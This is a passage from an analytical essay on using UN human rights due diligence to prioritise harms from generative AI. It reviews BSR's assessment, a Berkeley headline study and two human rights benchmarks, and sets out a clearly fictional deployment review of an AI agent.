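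A short list may also be easier to enforce. A company can promise to stop when a model crosses one of a few measurable thresholds, but it could hardly promise to stop for every harm that hundreds of millions of users might suffer. If it tried, it would probably weaken the promise until it could keep it. Anthropic gives a similar reason for focusing its policy on the catastrophic risks it considers most important.

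OpenAI paused work when Astra approached a threshold, which suggests that a short list can restrain a company even when stopping is expensive. Anthropic also had a short list, but it replaced its general commitment to pause with one that depends on competitors. Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, which may add to the pressure to promise less.

These arguments support keeping a short list of harms that automatically stop a release, but they don't justify testing only for those harms. A developer could test for many others, including dangerous medical advice in less common languages, and decide case by case whether to fix the model, limit its use or delay its release.

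## Applying the severity criteria to generative AI models

A developer that tests a model for more than a few extreme harms will probably find more problems than it can fix before release, so it needs a way to rank them. It can rank them by severity, which the UN Guiding Principles define in terms of scale, scope and irremediability. Since 2025, a consultancy and three groups of researchers have tried to apply human rights standards to generative AI. Their work gives developers a better idea of where to look for harm, but not yet a reliable way to measure a harm's severity from what a model writes.

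### BSR's assessment of the industry

BSR's *A Human Rights Assessment of the Generative AI Value Chain* (2025) covers the whole industry instead of one product. *Human Rights Across the Generative AI Value Chain* (Hoh, Nigam and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a response to company AI policies that take too little account of human rights. The assessment divides the industry into five parts: data suppliers, developers of the underlying models, downstream developers who build products on those models, deployers who offer the products to users, and the users themselves. One company can belong to several of these parts. OpenAI, for example, supplies some of its own data, develops models, builds ChatGPT on them and offers it to the public.

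BSR illustrates how several parties can be involved in one harm with a hypothetical chatbot that often gives speakers of Palestinian Arabic false information about government services. The table lists each party's involvement in that harm alongside some of the general recommendations.

| Part of the chain | Its share in the harm | What BSR asks of it |
|---|---|---|
| Data supplier | Provides too little text in Palestinian Arabic | Document what its datasets contain, and give data workers fair pay and conditions |
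| Model developer | Tests the model in English, European languages and Standard Arabic, but not in Palestinian Arabic | Set standards for the data it buys, publish the model's limits, advise those who build on it and make careful choices about access |
| Downstream developer | Advertises the chatbot as intelligent in any language | Involve users throughout the design and give them an easy way to report problems |
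| Deployer | Uses the chatbot to advise people on benefits without testing it in Palestinian Arabic | Train staff and report problems to the downstream developer |
| User | Follows the false instructions and gets benefits late | No formal recommendation, because the UN's principles address governments and companies |

BSR does not expect model developers to remove every risk, because they can't foresee every use. A children's tutoring chatbot should never write "I will kill you", but a novelist may want that line. The companies nearest to users know the setting better, but many are small and lack the money or technical skill to fix a problem. Leaving some risks to these companies is sensible when the harm depends on the setting, but it works less well for errors that are dangerous everywhere, such as telling an arthritis patient to take methotrexate every day. A developer that runs its own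 chatbot also has far less excuse for not knowing how people use it.

According to BSR, a model developer will seldom be the sole cause of a harm, so the usual question is whether it contributed to the harm or is only directly linked to it. The answer depends largely on what the developer could have foreseen and what precautions it took. A company that releases an image generator without safeguards against fake nudes of real people may be contributing to the abuse that follows. With adequate safeguards, it would probably be only directly linked. When several companies must work together on a remedy, BSR wants victims to have a single point of contact so that the companies can't blame one another. The companies would still have to agree on which of them takes that role.

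### Why BSR did not rank the harms

BSR interviewed people from every part of the industry, along with researchers and civil society groups, and drew on unpublished assessments of particular AI products. Employees of OpenAI and Google gave advice, and Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft are among BSR's members, so the industry had many chances to give its views. The researchers and civil society groups spoke for the people at risk. The UN accepts this kind of indirect consultation where a company can't consult those people directly, but BSR could have interviewed at least some groups, such as women whose photographs someone had turned into fake nudes or speakers of languages that chatbots handle badly.

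The severity criteria proved hard to apply to a whole industry. Generative AI could affect billions of people, so almost any harm would be very large in scope, and scope does little to distinguish one harm from another. Scale and irremediability depend on the circumstances, and BSR thought estimating likelihood would be less informative than it is for a single product. It therefore named six groups of rights as the most exposed, without ranking them by severity: equality; access to information; privacy; economic, social and cultural rights; bodily integrity; and freedom of thought.

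The list helps a developer notice harms it might have missed, but not prioritize them. Its examples include an image generator that disproportionately shows doctors as white men and a cloned voice that asks someone to come to a place where they may be mugged or assaulted. A developer with one month left before release could not learn from the assessment which of these to fix first. Under bodily integrity, BSR lists incitement, harassment and failures of critical systems, but surprisingly omits help with making weapons, which it mentions elsewhere as a dangerous capability. Frontier safety frameworks, by contrast, cover weapons in detail but largely leave out discrimination.

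Assessors can apply the severity criteria only to a specific harm. "A risk to bodily integrity" is too vague to rate, but doctors can say what a daily dose of methotrexate does to a patient. An assessor therefore has to choose a particular use of a model before ranking any harms.

### The Berkeley framework

Raman, Chabot and Popken (2025), in *Assessing Human Rights Risks in AI*, took this narrower approach. Working with the Human Rights Center at the University of California, Berkeley, they proposed a method with three steps:

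1. The assessor picks a real setting, such as a newsroom or a bank, and works out which of the model's tasks there could harm people's rights. Common tasks come first, along with those that affect many people or vulnerable groups.
2. The assessor decides what counts as a bad output and builds measures of it. The rate of bad outputs stands in for likelihood, a rating of how bad they are stands in for scale, and differences between social groups stand in for scope.
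3. The assessor interprets the numbers for each right separately, and only then considers whether anyone could put the harm right.

Raman and colleagues tried the method on a false claim from the US presidential debate of 10 September 2024. Donald Trump said that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating residents' pets, and the claim spread even though the moderators quickly said it was false. The researchers looked at how AI models would write headlines for news stories about it. Newsrooms already use AI for this task, and many people read only the headline. The researchers identified two rights at risk: access to information, if a headline repeated the claim without correcting it, and freedom of thought, if a headline slanted the story.

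The researchers collected 14 articles published within three days of the claim, from six national outlets, four international ones, three Ohio newspapers and *The Haitian Times*. They gave each article to five models with 12 versions of the instruction, which included requests for Associated Press house style, for a summary, and for a headline that was "clear, unbiased" or "factual, informative". Two of the researchers labelled 120 of the headlines by hand, and a program labelled the full set by searching for keywords.

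Overall, 53.3% of the headlines corrected the claim explicitly, for instance by calling it false. Another 28.2% corrected it implicitly, such as by reporting that Ohio's leaders denied it, and 18.5% did not correct it. The last column of the table is the product of the two columns before it and shows how often each model wrote a headline that both left the claim uncorrected and named Haitians.

| Model | Explicit correction | Implicit correction | No correction | Share of uncorrected headlines that named Haitians | Uncorrected and named Haitians, as a share of all headlines |
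|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 65.8% | 20.4% | 13.8% | 72.8% | 10.0% |
| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 30.8% | 12.8% | 51.9% | 6.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 50.0% | 32.4% | 17.7% | 71.8% | 12.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 48.2% | 27.0% | 24.8% | 69.1% | 17.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46.3% | 30.5% | 23.3% | 62.9% | 14.7% |

Newer models have since superseded all five, so the results are useful mainly as a trial of the method.

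Claude made the most explicit corrections, but it also named Haitians most often in the headlines where it made no correction. Raman and colleagues take this as a warning that a model can be more accurate overall and still do more damage to a particular group when it fails. That possibility is a good reason to look beyond the overall failure rate, but these numbers are weak evidence of it. Claude's rate of naming Haitians in uncorrected headlines was only one percentage point higher than DeepSeek's. More importantly, Claude failed less often than every model except GPT-4o. Out of 1,000 headlines from each model, about 100 of Claude's would have repeated or hinted at the claim and named Haitians, compared with about 171 of Llama's.

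To study freedom of thought, the researchers used software that turns each headline into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. They then placed the headlines on a scale from left-leaning to right-leaning and compared each one with the original. The models significantly exaggerated the original's slant in 3.0% of cases and reversed it in 0.2%. Gemini exaggerated most often, at 5.8%. Only two of the 14 original headlines named Haitians, but all five models did so far more often, raising the rate by 58 to 69 percentage points.

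Raman and colleagues then rated the risk to each right across all five models.

| | Access to information | Freedom of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Medium | High |
| Scope | High | Medium |
| Likelihood | Medium | High |
| Chance of remedy | Limited | Limited |

The researchers stress that the measurements only provide evidence for these judgements, but a reader can't easily see how they led to the ratings. The researchers rated likelihood "medium" for leaving the claim uncorrected, which the models did 18.5% of the time, and "high" for exaggerating or reversing a headline's slant, which they did about 3% of the time. The extra mentions of Haitians may explain the difference, but the researchers set no cut-offs for low, medium or high, so another assessor could reverse the two ratings using the same numbers.

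### What the measures leave out

Raman and colleagues use the UN's definition of scope, the number of people affected, but measure it by counting words such as "Haitian" and "migrant". A word count can't show how many people saw a headline or how many Haitians suffered because of it. It would give a national newspaper's headline the same weight as one in a small local paper. Naming the group also isn't always harmful. One of the two original headlines that named Haitians came from *The Haitian Times*, which called Trump's claims racist. The researchers acknowledge that leaving the word out can hide whom the claim targeted, so a lower count isn't clearly better than a higher one, or worse.

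The measure of scale has a similar problem, because it is based on how well a headline corrects the claim and not on how badly anyone suffers. One of the headlines labelled as uncorrected reported that Trump had renewed his claim about Haitian migrants eating pets. Another said the mayor of Findlay, a different Ohio city, was managing a growing Haitian population, and did not mention pets. The first seems much more likely to turn readers against Haitians, but both count as the same kind of failure.

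The keyword program's labels differed from the human ones 21.4% of the time. This error rate was higher than the share of headlines the program classed as uncorrected, so the gap of one percentage point between Claude and GPT-4o in uncorrected headlines means very little.

All the headlines concerned one false claim, in English, about American politics. Raman and colleagues defend this narrow scope by arguing that a company needs conclusions only about the setting it is assessing. That is a fair answer for a newspaper choosing a model, but it is much less helpful to the developer of a general model, which people will also use in clinics, banks and welfare offices. The developer can't run a separate study for each use, so it has to pick a few, and it will mostly find harms in the uses it picked.

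Raman and colleagues don't measure irremediability because it depends on the person or organisation using the model, and they discuss it only when they interpret the results. It does vary with the user, since a newspaper can print a correction while an anonymous social media account probably won't. But their main test of whether a harm is remediable is whether human review or oversight could deal with it, while the UN's criterion is about repairing harm rather than preventing it. Having an editor fix bad headlines before publication makes harm less likely but no easier to repair.

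Some irremediable harms are also easy to recognise from the output. If a model recommends a dangerous dose to a patient, a doctor can tell that the likely result is death or permanent damage without knowing which app the patient used. Leaving irremediability out of the measurements makes it easier to overlook harms that should often come first. In the invented gold mine example, the mercury vapour ranked ahead of the dust because of irremediability.

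### How much of severity shows in an output?

The methotrexate example shows which parts of severity a developer can measure by testing a model. Suppose 50,000 arthritis patients a year ask the model, in the affected language, how often to take the drug. The model tells 2% of them to take it every day, and 30% of the patients who get this answer follow it. The number of people harmed is then:

50,000 × 0.02 × 0.30 = 300

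Only the 2% error rate comes from testing the model's answers. The developer would have to estimate the number of patients asking from its usage records, or from records of similar products if the model is new. To estimate the 30%, it would have to study how people act on medical advice from a chatbot. A developer that knew only the error rate could not estimate how many people the model would harm.

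Rating the scale and irremediability of harm from wrong medical advice requires medical knowledge but no usage data. A doctor could give both the highest rating after reading one wrong answer. Even an expert would struggle to rate the harm from a misleading headline, because it depends on how thousands of readers behave towards their neighbours. Developers can therefore learn a good deal from testing outputs about injuries that follow directly from bad advice, but much less about harms that spread through public opinion.

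The same calculation shows why a low error rate can be misleading. A developer might accept a 2% error rate in a model that recommends films. In this case, errors at the same rate would injure or kill 300 people, and halving the rate would still leave 150. The UN's criteria help most here, because a developer who applies them won't treat two equal error rates as equally serious.

### Testing what models know about human rights

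Two groups have built benchmarks (fixed sets of questions for comparing models) that test how models reason about human rights, rather than how a particular product affects people.

*Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (Thais, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can analyse a situation as a human rights lawyer would. Its benchmark, HumRightsBench, is a pilot that covers only the right to water. One scenario is set in Aqualess Heights, an invented settlement where the public taps are often dry and water from private wells is unsafe and costs several days' wages. In one version, women and children walk for hours to reach contaminated sources. In another, the government spends its budget on industrial projects instead of pipes.

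The model has to identify the kind of violation, pick the relevant law, rank several laws by their authority and relevance, and propose remedies. In May 2026, the researchers tested three leading commercial models and Qwen 3.5-9B, a much smaller model that users can run themselves. They repeated each question five times and shuffled the order of the answers.

| Task | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3 | Qwen 3.5-9B |
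|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identify the violation (first question) | 52.0% | 47.3% | 54.0% | 39.4% |
| Identify the violation (second question) | 67.5% | 59.5% | 71.0% | 51.9% |
| Pick the relevant law | 71.5% | 77.4% | 76.5% | 49.4% |
| Rank the laws | 22.5% | 18.0% | 24.0% | 2.5% |
| Propose remedies | 55.0% | 52.0% | 63.0% | 53.1% |
| **Overall** | **53.7%** | **50.8%** | **57.7%** | **33.9%** |

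Thais and colleagues conclude that current models are not good enough for human rights reasoning. The scores are low, but flaws in some of the questions may be part of the reason. Human rights experts who reviewed the benchmark approved 91.3% of the questions about picking a law but only 63.3% of those about ranking laws, where the models did worst. Reviewers also pointed out that some situations could involve more than one kind of violation. Three scenarios got no expert ratings because too many reviewers dropped out.

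The scores for remedies deserve the least confidence. A program compared each model's proposals with a reference list, and the researchers set the program's pass mark using 40 answers that two people had rated. The two raters agreed on which answers were good enough barely more often than chance, so a pass mark based on their ratings can't establish whether a set of remedies is adequate.

The larger benchmark, *UDHRBench* (Raad, Morssy and colleagues, 2026), covers all 30 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the researchers put its 1,124 questions to four models and collected 4,496 answers. Half the questions called for a yes or no with a short justification. The other half used realistic scenarios, moral dilemmas or built-in assumptions to draw out reasoning that might otherwise stay hidden. Two of the researchers wrote all the questions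 and judged whether each answer was consistent with the Declaration.

| | ChatGPT 5.1 | Grok 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Fanar 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 73.1% | 45.4% | 48.8% | 50.3% |
| Partly consistent | 15.5% | 12.5% | 15.5% | 27.0% |
| Inconsistent | 11.2% | 42.1% | 35.8% | 10.2% |
| No usable answer | 0.1% | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |

Fanar, a Qatari model, had the fewest inconsistent answers, but it gave no usable answer to one question in eight. The comparison may favour ChatGPT, because the researchers paid for access to it and used the free versions of the other three.

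The models rarely rejected a right openly. More often, they used an argument about efficiency, safety or the greater good to reach a conclusion that the researchers considered a violation. When asked whether a government should seize an indigenous burial ground to build a hospital for 50,000 people, ChatGPT gave priority to the community's rights, while Grok supported the seizure. Raad and colleagues argue that ordinary safety filters would miss such answers because the answers contain no slurs or incitement. That seems likely, and it is the most useful finding for developers, who may otherwise assume that a polite answer is harmless.

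But several of the "inconsistent" answers are open to debate. Grok and Gemini said the state could justifiably detain someone who had made credible public threats to kill. The researchers marked this as a violation of Article 9 because the person had not yet committed any violence. But Article 9 forbids *arbitrary* arrest and detention, and many countries treat a credible death threat as a crime. The people under threat also have a right to life. The burial ground question sets the community's rights against patients' right to health, and BSR developed its counterbalancing tests for this kind of conflict. In such cases, a model may lose marks for disagreeing with the two researchers even if many human rights lawyers would share its view.

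The two researchers agreed on 81.9% of the 270 answers that they checked for each other. This shows that they applied their standard fairly consistently, but not that other experts would accept it. They met the same difficulty when they tried to automate the marking. AI judges matched the human labels well on clear cases, and the best scored 89.8% on a measure that counts both missed violations and false alarms. But the judges disagreed sharply on the partly consistent answers, which the researchers had left out of that score. Under the same instructions, ChatGPT labelled 62.3% of these answers inconsistent, while Fanar labelled 90.8% consistent. A developer could therefore get a better score for its model just by choosing a more lenient judge.

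### Recognising a violation and contributing to one

A model can do well on either benchmark and still harm people in use, because ordinary requests seldom mention human rights. If someone asks a model whether an employer may reject women because of their sex, the model will probably say no. But a manager is more likely to upload 200 CVs and ask for the ten best. A model that learned from past hiring to associate success with men may then rank women lower, without saying anything about equality that a benchmark could mark as wrong. To find this problem, a developer would have to compare how the model ranks pairs of CVs that are identical except for the name.

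Many harms also do not depend on how well a model reasons about rights. The model that gives the wrong dose of methotrexate may be able to explain the right to health perfectly. It fails because its medical information in one language is wrong, and more training in human rights law would not correct that.

Conversely, a model may fail to name the treaty that protects the right to water and still give a villager sound advice on making water safe to drink. Raad and colleagues caution that they deliberately made their questions harder than everyday requests. They judged 42.1% of Grok's answers inconsistent, but that figure therefore doesn't estimate how often Grok harms anyone's rights in normal use.

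Recognising violations does matter for some uses, such as when people ask chatbots for legal advice or companies use AI to search their supply chains for abuses. A model that overlooks a violation in a test scenario may overlook one in a supplier's factory, or while acting on its own as an agent. Thais and colleagues suggest that results from their benchmark could also support the rights assessments required by Article 27 of the EU AI Act. For example, a city assessing a system that scores housing benefit applications could use the results to help decide whether to trust a model to draft the assessment. But it would still have to find out from its own records and applicants whether the system wrongly refuses people the benefit.

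Whether a developer contributes to a harm also depends on its own decisions, which neither benchmark measures. If its testers found the methotrexate error before launch and its managers released the model without fixing it, the developer would be contributing to the poisonings under the UN Guiding Principles, even if the model had a perfect score on both benchmarks.

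## A deployment review built on human rights due diligence

A developer could use due diligence to choose which harms its deployment review covers, then address those harms with its existing tests and safeguards. The following example shows how this might work. The developer, its product and all figures about them are fictional.

### Five harms from one AI agent

The developer is three months from releasing an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself instead of only answering questions. The agent can search the web, open files, edit images, match photographs of faces, remember earlier tasks and pass work to other agents. The developer will offer it to the public through an app and sell it to companies and government agencies, which can connect it to their own records.

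The review begins with a broad search for harm. The OECD has gathered examples of uses that existing frameworks treat as high-risk, among them weapons development, policing, migration control and decisions about public services. It leaves each company to work out its own priorities. Campaigners objected in OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* that the guidance fails to identify AI's many risks to people and the environment. The developer therefore treats the examples as a starting point, goes through the full list of human rights with outside experts, and picks five harms for closer study:

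- **Weapon:** the agent helps a small group make and release a biological weapon.
- **Sexual images:** users make realistic sexual images of real people without their consent.
- **Stalking:** a violent man asks the agent to find his former partner, and it works out her new address from scattered posts and records.
- **Immigration:** an enforcement agency uses the agent to match faces and files, and officers detain people whom it has wrongly identified.
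- **Benefits:** a welfare office uses the agent to review claims, and it wrongly stops payments.

There is evidence for some of these. Yang (2026), in *Evolving Human Rights Due Diligence and Impact Assessments*, cites research in which language models inferred personal details such as location and income from Reddit profiles with up to 85% accuracy, even when the profiles were anonymous. Rights advocates told the news site Context that US immigration officials had repeatedly acted on inaccurate AI data in 2025. The cases included a US citizen arrested in Philadelphia and another held at gunpoint in Virginia, both of whom were later freed.

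The developer estimates what would happen in the first year if it released the agent without special safeguards. It scores each component of severity from 1 to 5, as BSR does, but bases scope on the number of people affected instead of their share of a population. Scope is 1 for fewer than 100 people and rises by a point with each tenfold increase, up to 5 for 100,000 or more. The last column shows the number of people multiplied by the likelihood.

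| Harm | People harmed if it happens | Scale | Scope | Irremediability | Severity (sum) | Likelihood | Expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | 100,000 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **15** | 1 in 10,000 | **10** |
| Sexual images | 30,000 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **12** | 100% (already happening with similar tools) | **30,000** |
| Stalking | 50 | 5 | 1 | 5 | **11** | 80% | **40** |
| Immigration | 400 | 4 | 2 | 4 | **10** | 50% | **200** |
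| Benefits | 40,000 | 3 | 4 | 2 | **9** | 40% | **16,000** |

Wrongful detention scores 4 for irremediability because nobody can give back the lost time, and an agency may deport someone into danger before a court corrects the mistake. The benefits errors score 2 because the office can repay most families, although some may already have lost their homes.

### Severity first, or the most people first?

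| Rank | By severity | By expected number harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weapon | Sexual images |
| 2 | Sexual images | Benefits |
| 3 | Stalking | Immigration |
| 4 | Immigration | Stalking |
| 5 | Benefits | Weapon |

The sexual images rank near the top either way, and stalking and immigration only swap places. More importantly, the weapon falls from first to last because a one-in-10,000 chance of harming 100,000 people means an expected ten people harmed, and the benefits errors rise from last to second because they affect so many families.

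Counting people treats a missed payment and a death as equal, which is clearly wrong. A better version of this approach would give graver harms more weight. But the weapon would rank above the benefits errors only if the developer counted each victim of the weapon as more than 1,600 people who lost benefits, and the UN Guiding Principles give no ratio for comparing the two harms.

The weapon's rank by expected victims also depends on a likelihood that nobody can measure well. If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected number rises to 1,000 and the weapon moves up to third. If the chance stays at 1 in 10,000 but the weapon starts a pandemic that harms a billion people, the expected number is 100,000 and the weapon comes first. Its severity score is 15 in every case. The main practical advantage of ranking by severity is that the developer can tell where to start without knowing the likelihood.

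The disadvantage is that the weapon would still rank first if the chance were one in a billion. To exclude far-fetched harms, the developer should score a harm only if experts can credibly explain how the agent could cause it. The OECD is less strict about the order than the United Nations. It expects a company facing both a rare, very severe risk and a common, milder one to monitor both and be ready to respond to whichever it considers more significant at the time.

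The developer can use the two rankings for different decisions. Severity should determine which harms it must never skip, while expected numbers can help it choose between safeguards. For example, a filter that blocks 90% of the sexual images would spare about 27,000 people in a year, so it is worth building immediately even though the weapon ranks higher in severity.

Some estimates depend on the customer more than on the agent. The developer assumed that the immigration agency would check two million people, that the agent would wrongly flag 0.1% of them, and that officers would detain one in five of those:

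2,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.2 = 400

If officers trusted the agent and detained everyone it flagged, the number would be 2,000, the scope score would rise to 3, and the harm would tie with stalking for third place. Testing the agent alone could not reveal this, because it depends on how officers respond to the flags.

### What the developer tests, bars and delays

In *Human Layer of AI* (Runyon, 2026), Faris Natour, an adviser at the consultancy Article One, says these assessments rarely end in a simple yes or no. A company may release a product with safeguards, or release it and be ready to pull back. The developer in this example blocks some features and customers, but not necessarily the whole agent.

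| Harm | Main test | Whom to consult | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon | Experts measure how much the agent helps novices, then try to get past its safeguards | Biosecurity and public health specialists | Delay the whole agent if novices can still get significant help |
| Sexual images | Testers try to make sexual images of adult volunteers | Survivors and the groups that support them | Delay image editing if methods open to an ordinary user still work |
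| Stalking | Testers ask the agent to find volunteers from scattered clues | Domestic violence shelters | Bar searches for private people's homes; delay web search if the agent still finds them |
| Immigration | Testers compare error rates between racial groups and in poor photographs | Immigration lawyers, migrants' groups and people whom officers wrongly detained | Bar use in choosing whom to arrest, detain or deport |
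| Benefits | The agent reviews old claims to which experts know the right answers | Claimants and welfare advisers | Allow only if a person approves each cut and payments continue during an appeal |

The developer writes down these conditions before it sees any results, because it will be under pressure to relax them once a launch date is close. The people it consults also see the draft conditions. A shelter worker might point out that a stalker will ask for a woman's gym or her child's school if the agent refuses to give her address. The developer would then have to widen both the test and the condition to cover such requests.

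The immigration use is barred completely because the people at risk have little power to correct a mistake. In a presentation reported by Yang, Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) singles out policing and immigration enforcement for this reason. She is particularly worried about systems that predict whom to target, match faces and manage the resulting cases with little human involvement. Parts of such systems already exist. According to Brookings' *How tech powers immigration enforcement*, Palantir received $30 million in May 2025 to build ImmigrationOS, a database meant to help the US government select and apprehend people.

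A contract would be a weak way to enforce the ban, since Microsoft had one with Israel's defence ministry and still failed to notice what Unit 8200 was storing. The developer therefore also turns off face matching for enforcement agencies. This prevents an agency from using the feature to identify a missing child, but the developer could review that use separately and allow it with its own limits. Ordinary office work needs checking too. Raman and colleagues cite cases in which AI translation errors led to the rejection of refugees' asylum applications.

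The agent may still go wrong in ways nobody tested, so the developer starts with 5,000 users and no government customers, and prepares a response plan that follows OECD recommendations. The plan sets out what would trigger a correction, who decides, which steps are automatic and whether the decision is binding. The engineer on duty can turn off a feature for everyone without asking the sales team. Turning it back on takes longer, because the OECD recommends a high bar for restoring a system known to be capable of harm, with thorough tests that ideally involve outsiders.

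### Why the review continues after release

An agent can become more dangerous without retraining. ECNL argues that due diligence must continue for as long as people use an agent, because the agent accumulates memory, gains access to new tools and takes on new uses. An agent that stores a user's questions about a woman's car, job and dog may eventually have enough information to find her, although each question seemed harmless at the time. Agents can also act on what they infer and share data with other services, so someone who agreed to the original use may not have agreed to later ones.

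Systems that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. BSR gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot for separate, harmless pieces of code and assembles them into a malicious program elsewhere. An agent that passes work to other agents could assemble the program itself. The developer therefore needs to test whole chains of tasks as well as single requests.

The developer decides in advance that it will reassess a harm if any of these things happens:

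- the agent gets a new tool, a longer memory or a new underlying model;
- a new kind of customer wants it, or an existing customer's country goes to war;
- someone finds a way round a safeguard against one of the five harms;
- one person dies or three people report the same serious harm;
- usage doubles.

The last trigger matters because more use causes more harm even if the error rate stays the same. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) also recommends tracking errors, discriminatory outcomes, security incidents and complaints during use, and updating an assessment after any material change in the model, its provider or its setting.

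A developer can reassess an agent without repeating the whole review. If it gives the agent a longer memory, it would repeat the stalking tests but probably not the tests on benefits.

### Where harmed people can complain

Most of the people at risk are not the developer's customers. A woman whose former classmate used the agent to make sexual images of her may never have used it herself, so a complaints button inside the app would not help her. The developer sets up a public website and telephone line that work without an account, and pays support groups to help people use them. An independent panel decides any complaint that the two sides can't settle. Unlike the women at Porgera, nobody has to give up the right to sue in return for help.

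People can complain only if they know what happened. Yang warns that those harmed by an agent may struggle to identify, document or contest the harm. A man detained by mistake may never learn that software picked him out. The developer therefore keeps a record of the agent's important actions and requires government customers to tell people when the agent contributed to a decision about them. These records create a privacy risk, so the developer limits who can see them and how long it keeps them.

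The right remedy depends on the harm. The developer can help remove sexual images, pay for counselling and compensate the victim. A welfare office should restore missing payments, and the developer should contribute if its agent's error caused further losses, such as an eviction. Someone wrongly detained needs their freedom and a corrected file first, then compensation. A lawyer could use the developer's records to help obtain all three. The OECD also counts shutting down a system as a possible guarantee that the harm will not recur. No company could remedy deaths from a biological weapon, which is another reason to put most of the effort on that risk into prevention.

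Complainants could also go to one of the OECD's National Contact Points, as opponents of the Marlin mine did, or to court. In the United States, a claim against a developer may be difficult. The law professor Ryan Calo says in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that courts are unlikely to hold AI makers liable without fault. A victim would have to prove negligence in how the company tested, released, monitored or protected its system. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that important gaps remain in liability for AI agents, especially for model developers. A good company mechanism is therefore worth having, but victims who were offered too little would have little bargaining power.

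### Too many uses, and too little time

Nobody can foresee everything that people will do with a general-purpose agent. Yang's examples range from booking a haircut to probing government systems with swarms of agents. But a developer doesn't need to study every use in the same depth. It can send every business customer a short questionnaire and closely examine only the uses that could seriously affect someone's life, such as decisions about jobs, liberty or welfare. Natour says one of his clients asks its product teams what a supervillain would do with the product.

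This reply rebuts the claim that the task is impossible, but any such sorting will miss something. A questionnaire about high-risk uses would not have uncovered the methotrexate error, which could come up in an ordinary conversation. The objection therefore holds against a single assessment before launch, but it is much weaker against a continuing one in which reviewers can learn from complaints.

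Harms that affect a whole society are harder to answer for. At a conference session recorded in Digital Watch's *WS #362 Incorporating Human Rights in AI Risk Management* (2025), Richard Ringfield of BSR asked whether an approach based on individual rights could capture AI's effects on education and employment. Jhalak Kakkar, a technology policy researcher in India, replied that lawyers are extending some rights, such as privacy, to groups and communities. That may help when an agent exposes data about a village, but it helps less if agents leave a generation of graduates with fewer first jobs, because there may be no employer that violated anyone's rights. Governments would need to deal with such effects in other ways.

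Developers may also object that they release new models faster than they can consult anyone. Consultation at even a single mine, Marlin, took months and missed many of the people affected. The OECD accepts that a large company can't consult people about every AI system at every stage. It suggests consulting at a more general level, applying the lessons to individual products, and saving product-specific consultation for high-risk contexts.

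For the invented agent, this could mean a standing panel of shelter workers, immigration lawyers, welfare advisers and survivors whom the developer pays to meet every month. They would already understand the technology when a new version arrived and could comment within days, so the objection fails for routine updates. The developer should delay a feature that creates a new and severe risk for people the panel doesn't represent, because it chose the release date and can change it.

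### When rights conflict

A safeguard can itself harm someone. If the agent refuses to discuss dangerous viruses, it may delay a vaccine researcher's work. A filter that blocks every nude image may block a guide to checking for breast cancer, and a ban on looking up addresses may hinder a journalist investigating a corrupt landlord.

BSR's counterbalancing tests can help here. In an election example, BSR asks whether a developer should stop its chatbot from discussing politics, since false answers could interfere with people's right to take part in public life. A complete ban may be unnecessary if the chatbot can reliably give polling dates and candidates' names. Stricter limits may be justified in the month of the vote, when errors could do the most damage. BSR accepts that several approaches may respect everyone's rights, and suggests consulting people to help choose between them.

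The same reasoning could let verified laboratories ask the agent more about viruses than the public can. But it doesn't determine how many delayed vaccine projects the developer should accept to make the agent safer. BSR does not allow a company to offset harms against benefits, while the OECD suggests that companies consider the benefits of using an AI system when they choose safeguards. A developer that follows both will still have to judge how much delay is acceptable.

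Raad and colleagues point out that international law allows no trade-offs over slavery, torture or arbitrary detention, so the developer can't justify helping an agency to detain people arbitrarily by arguing that this makes border control more efficient. People will still disagree about which detentions are arbitrary. Like any other kind of review, due diligence often leaves more than one defensible answer, but it at least requires the developer to explain whose rights it has limited and why.

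### Extreme risks and uncertain scores

The developer can talk to survivors of image abuse, but it can't identify the future victims of a biological weapon, since anyone might be among them. Biosecurity specialists can improve the tests, but they can't speak for everyone who might die, and consulting a sample of the public would not help much in designing a laboratory study.

The public does have a legitimate view on a separate question, which is how much risk is acceptable. A company that expects large profits from the agent may tolerate a one-in-10,000 chance of harming 100,000 people, while those who bear the risk and get little in return may not. This objection succeeds because, although due diligence explains why the weapon deserves priority, consultation can't give one company a mandate to accept such a risk on behalf of billions of people. An elected government or an international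 agreement would have a better claim to set the limit.

The scores also look more exact than they are. In the severity ranking, only the weapon would be sure to keep its place, which is first, if the developer changed any one score by a point. Every other harm is one point from its neighbour, so a single change could produce a tie. For example, an assessor could defend giving both sexual images and wrongful detention a 5 for scale.

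The developer could reduce this problem by publishing ranges and reasons instead of totals, and by checking whether a plausible change in the scoring would alter a decision. Here it mostly would not, since every harm gets a test and a safeguard regardless of its rank. The order would matter if the developer could afford only two of the five tests. The choice between sexual images and stalking for the second test would then rest on a one-point difference that means very little, and the developer should seek funding for more tests before trying to improve the formula. The developer shouldn't use the totals to settle close cases, but it still needs to ask how grave, widespread and permanent each harm would be.

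### Is the customer responsible?

The immigration agency that detained the wrong people and the user who made the sexual images bear the main responsibility for the harm, but it is not theirs alone to deal with. The OECD says that "one enterprise's responsibility should not be shifted to others", and it gives two examples that help show where the developer's share begins.

In one OECD example, a company sells software that monitors workers' emails and flags signs of discontent. The customer, which authorities have reportedly fined for illegal union-busting, uses the software to find and dismiss union organisers. The seller contributes to the harm because it designed a product likely to cause such harm, left out adequate safeguards and sold it to a customer with a bad record. In the other example, a university gets the same software for a productivity study and secretly uses it on its own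 staff. Here the OECD thinks the seller did not contribute substantially to the harm, because it had no good reason to expect that harm.

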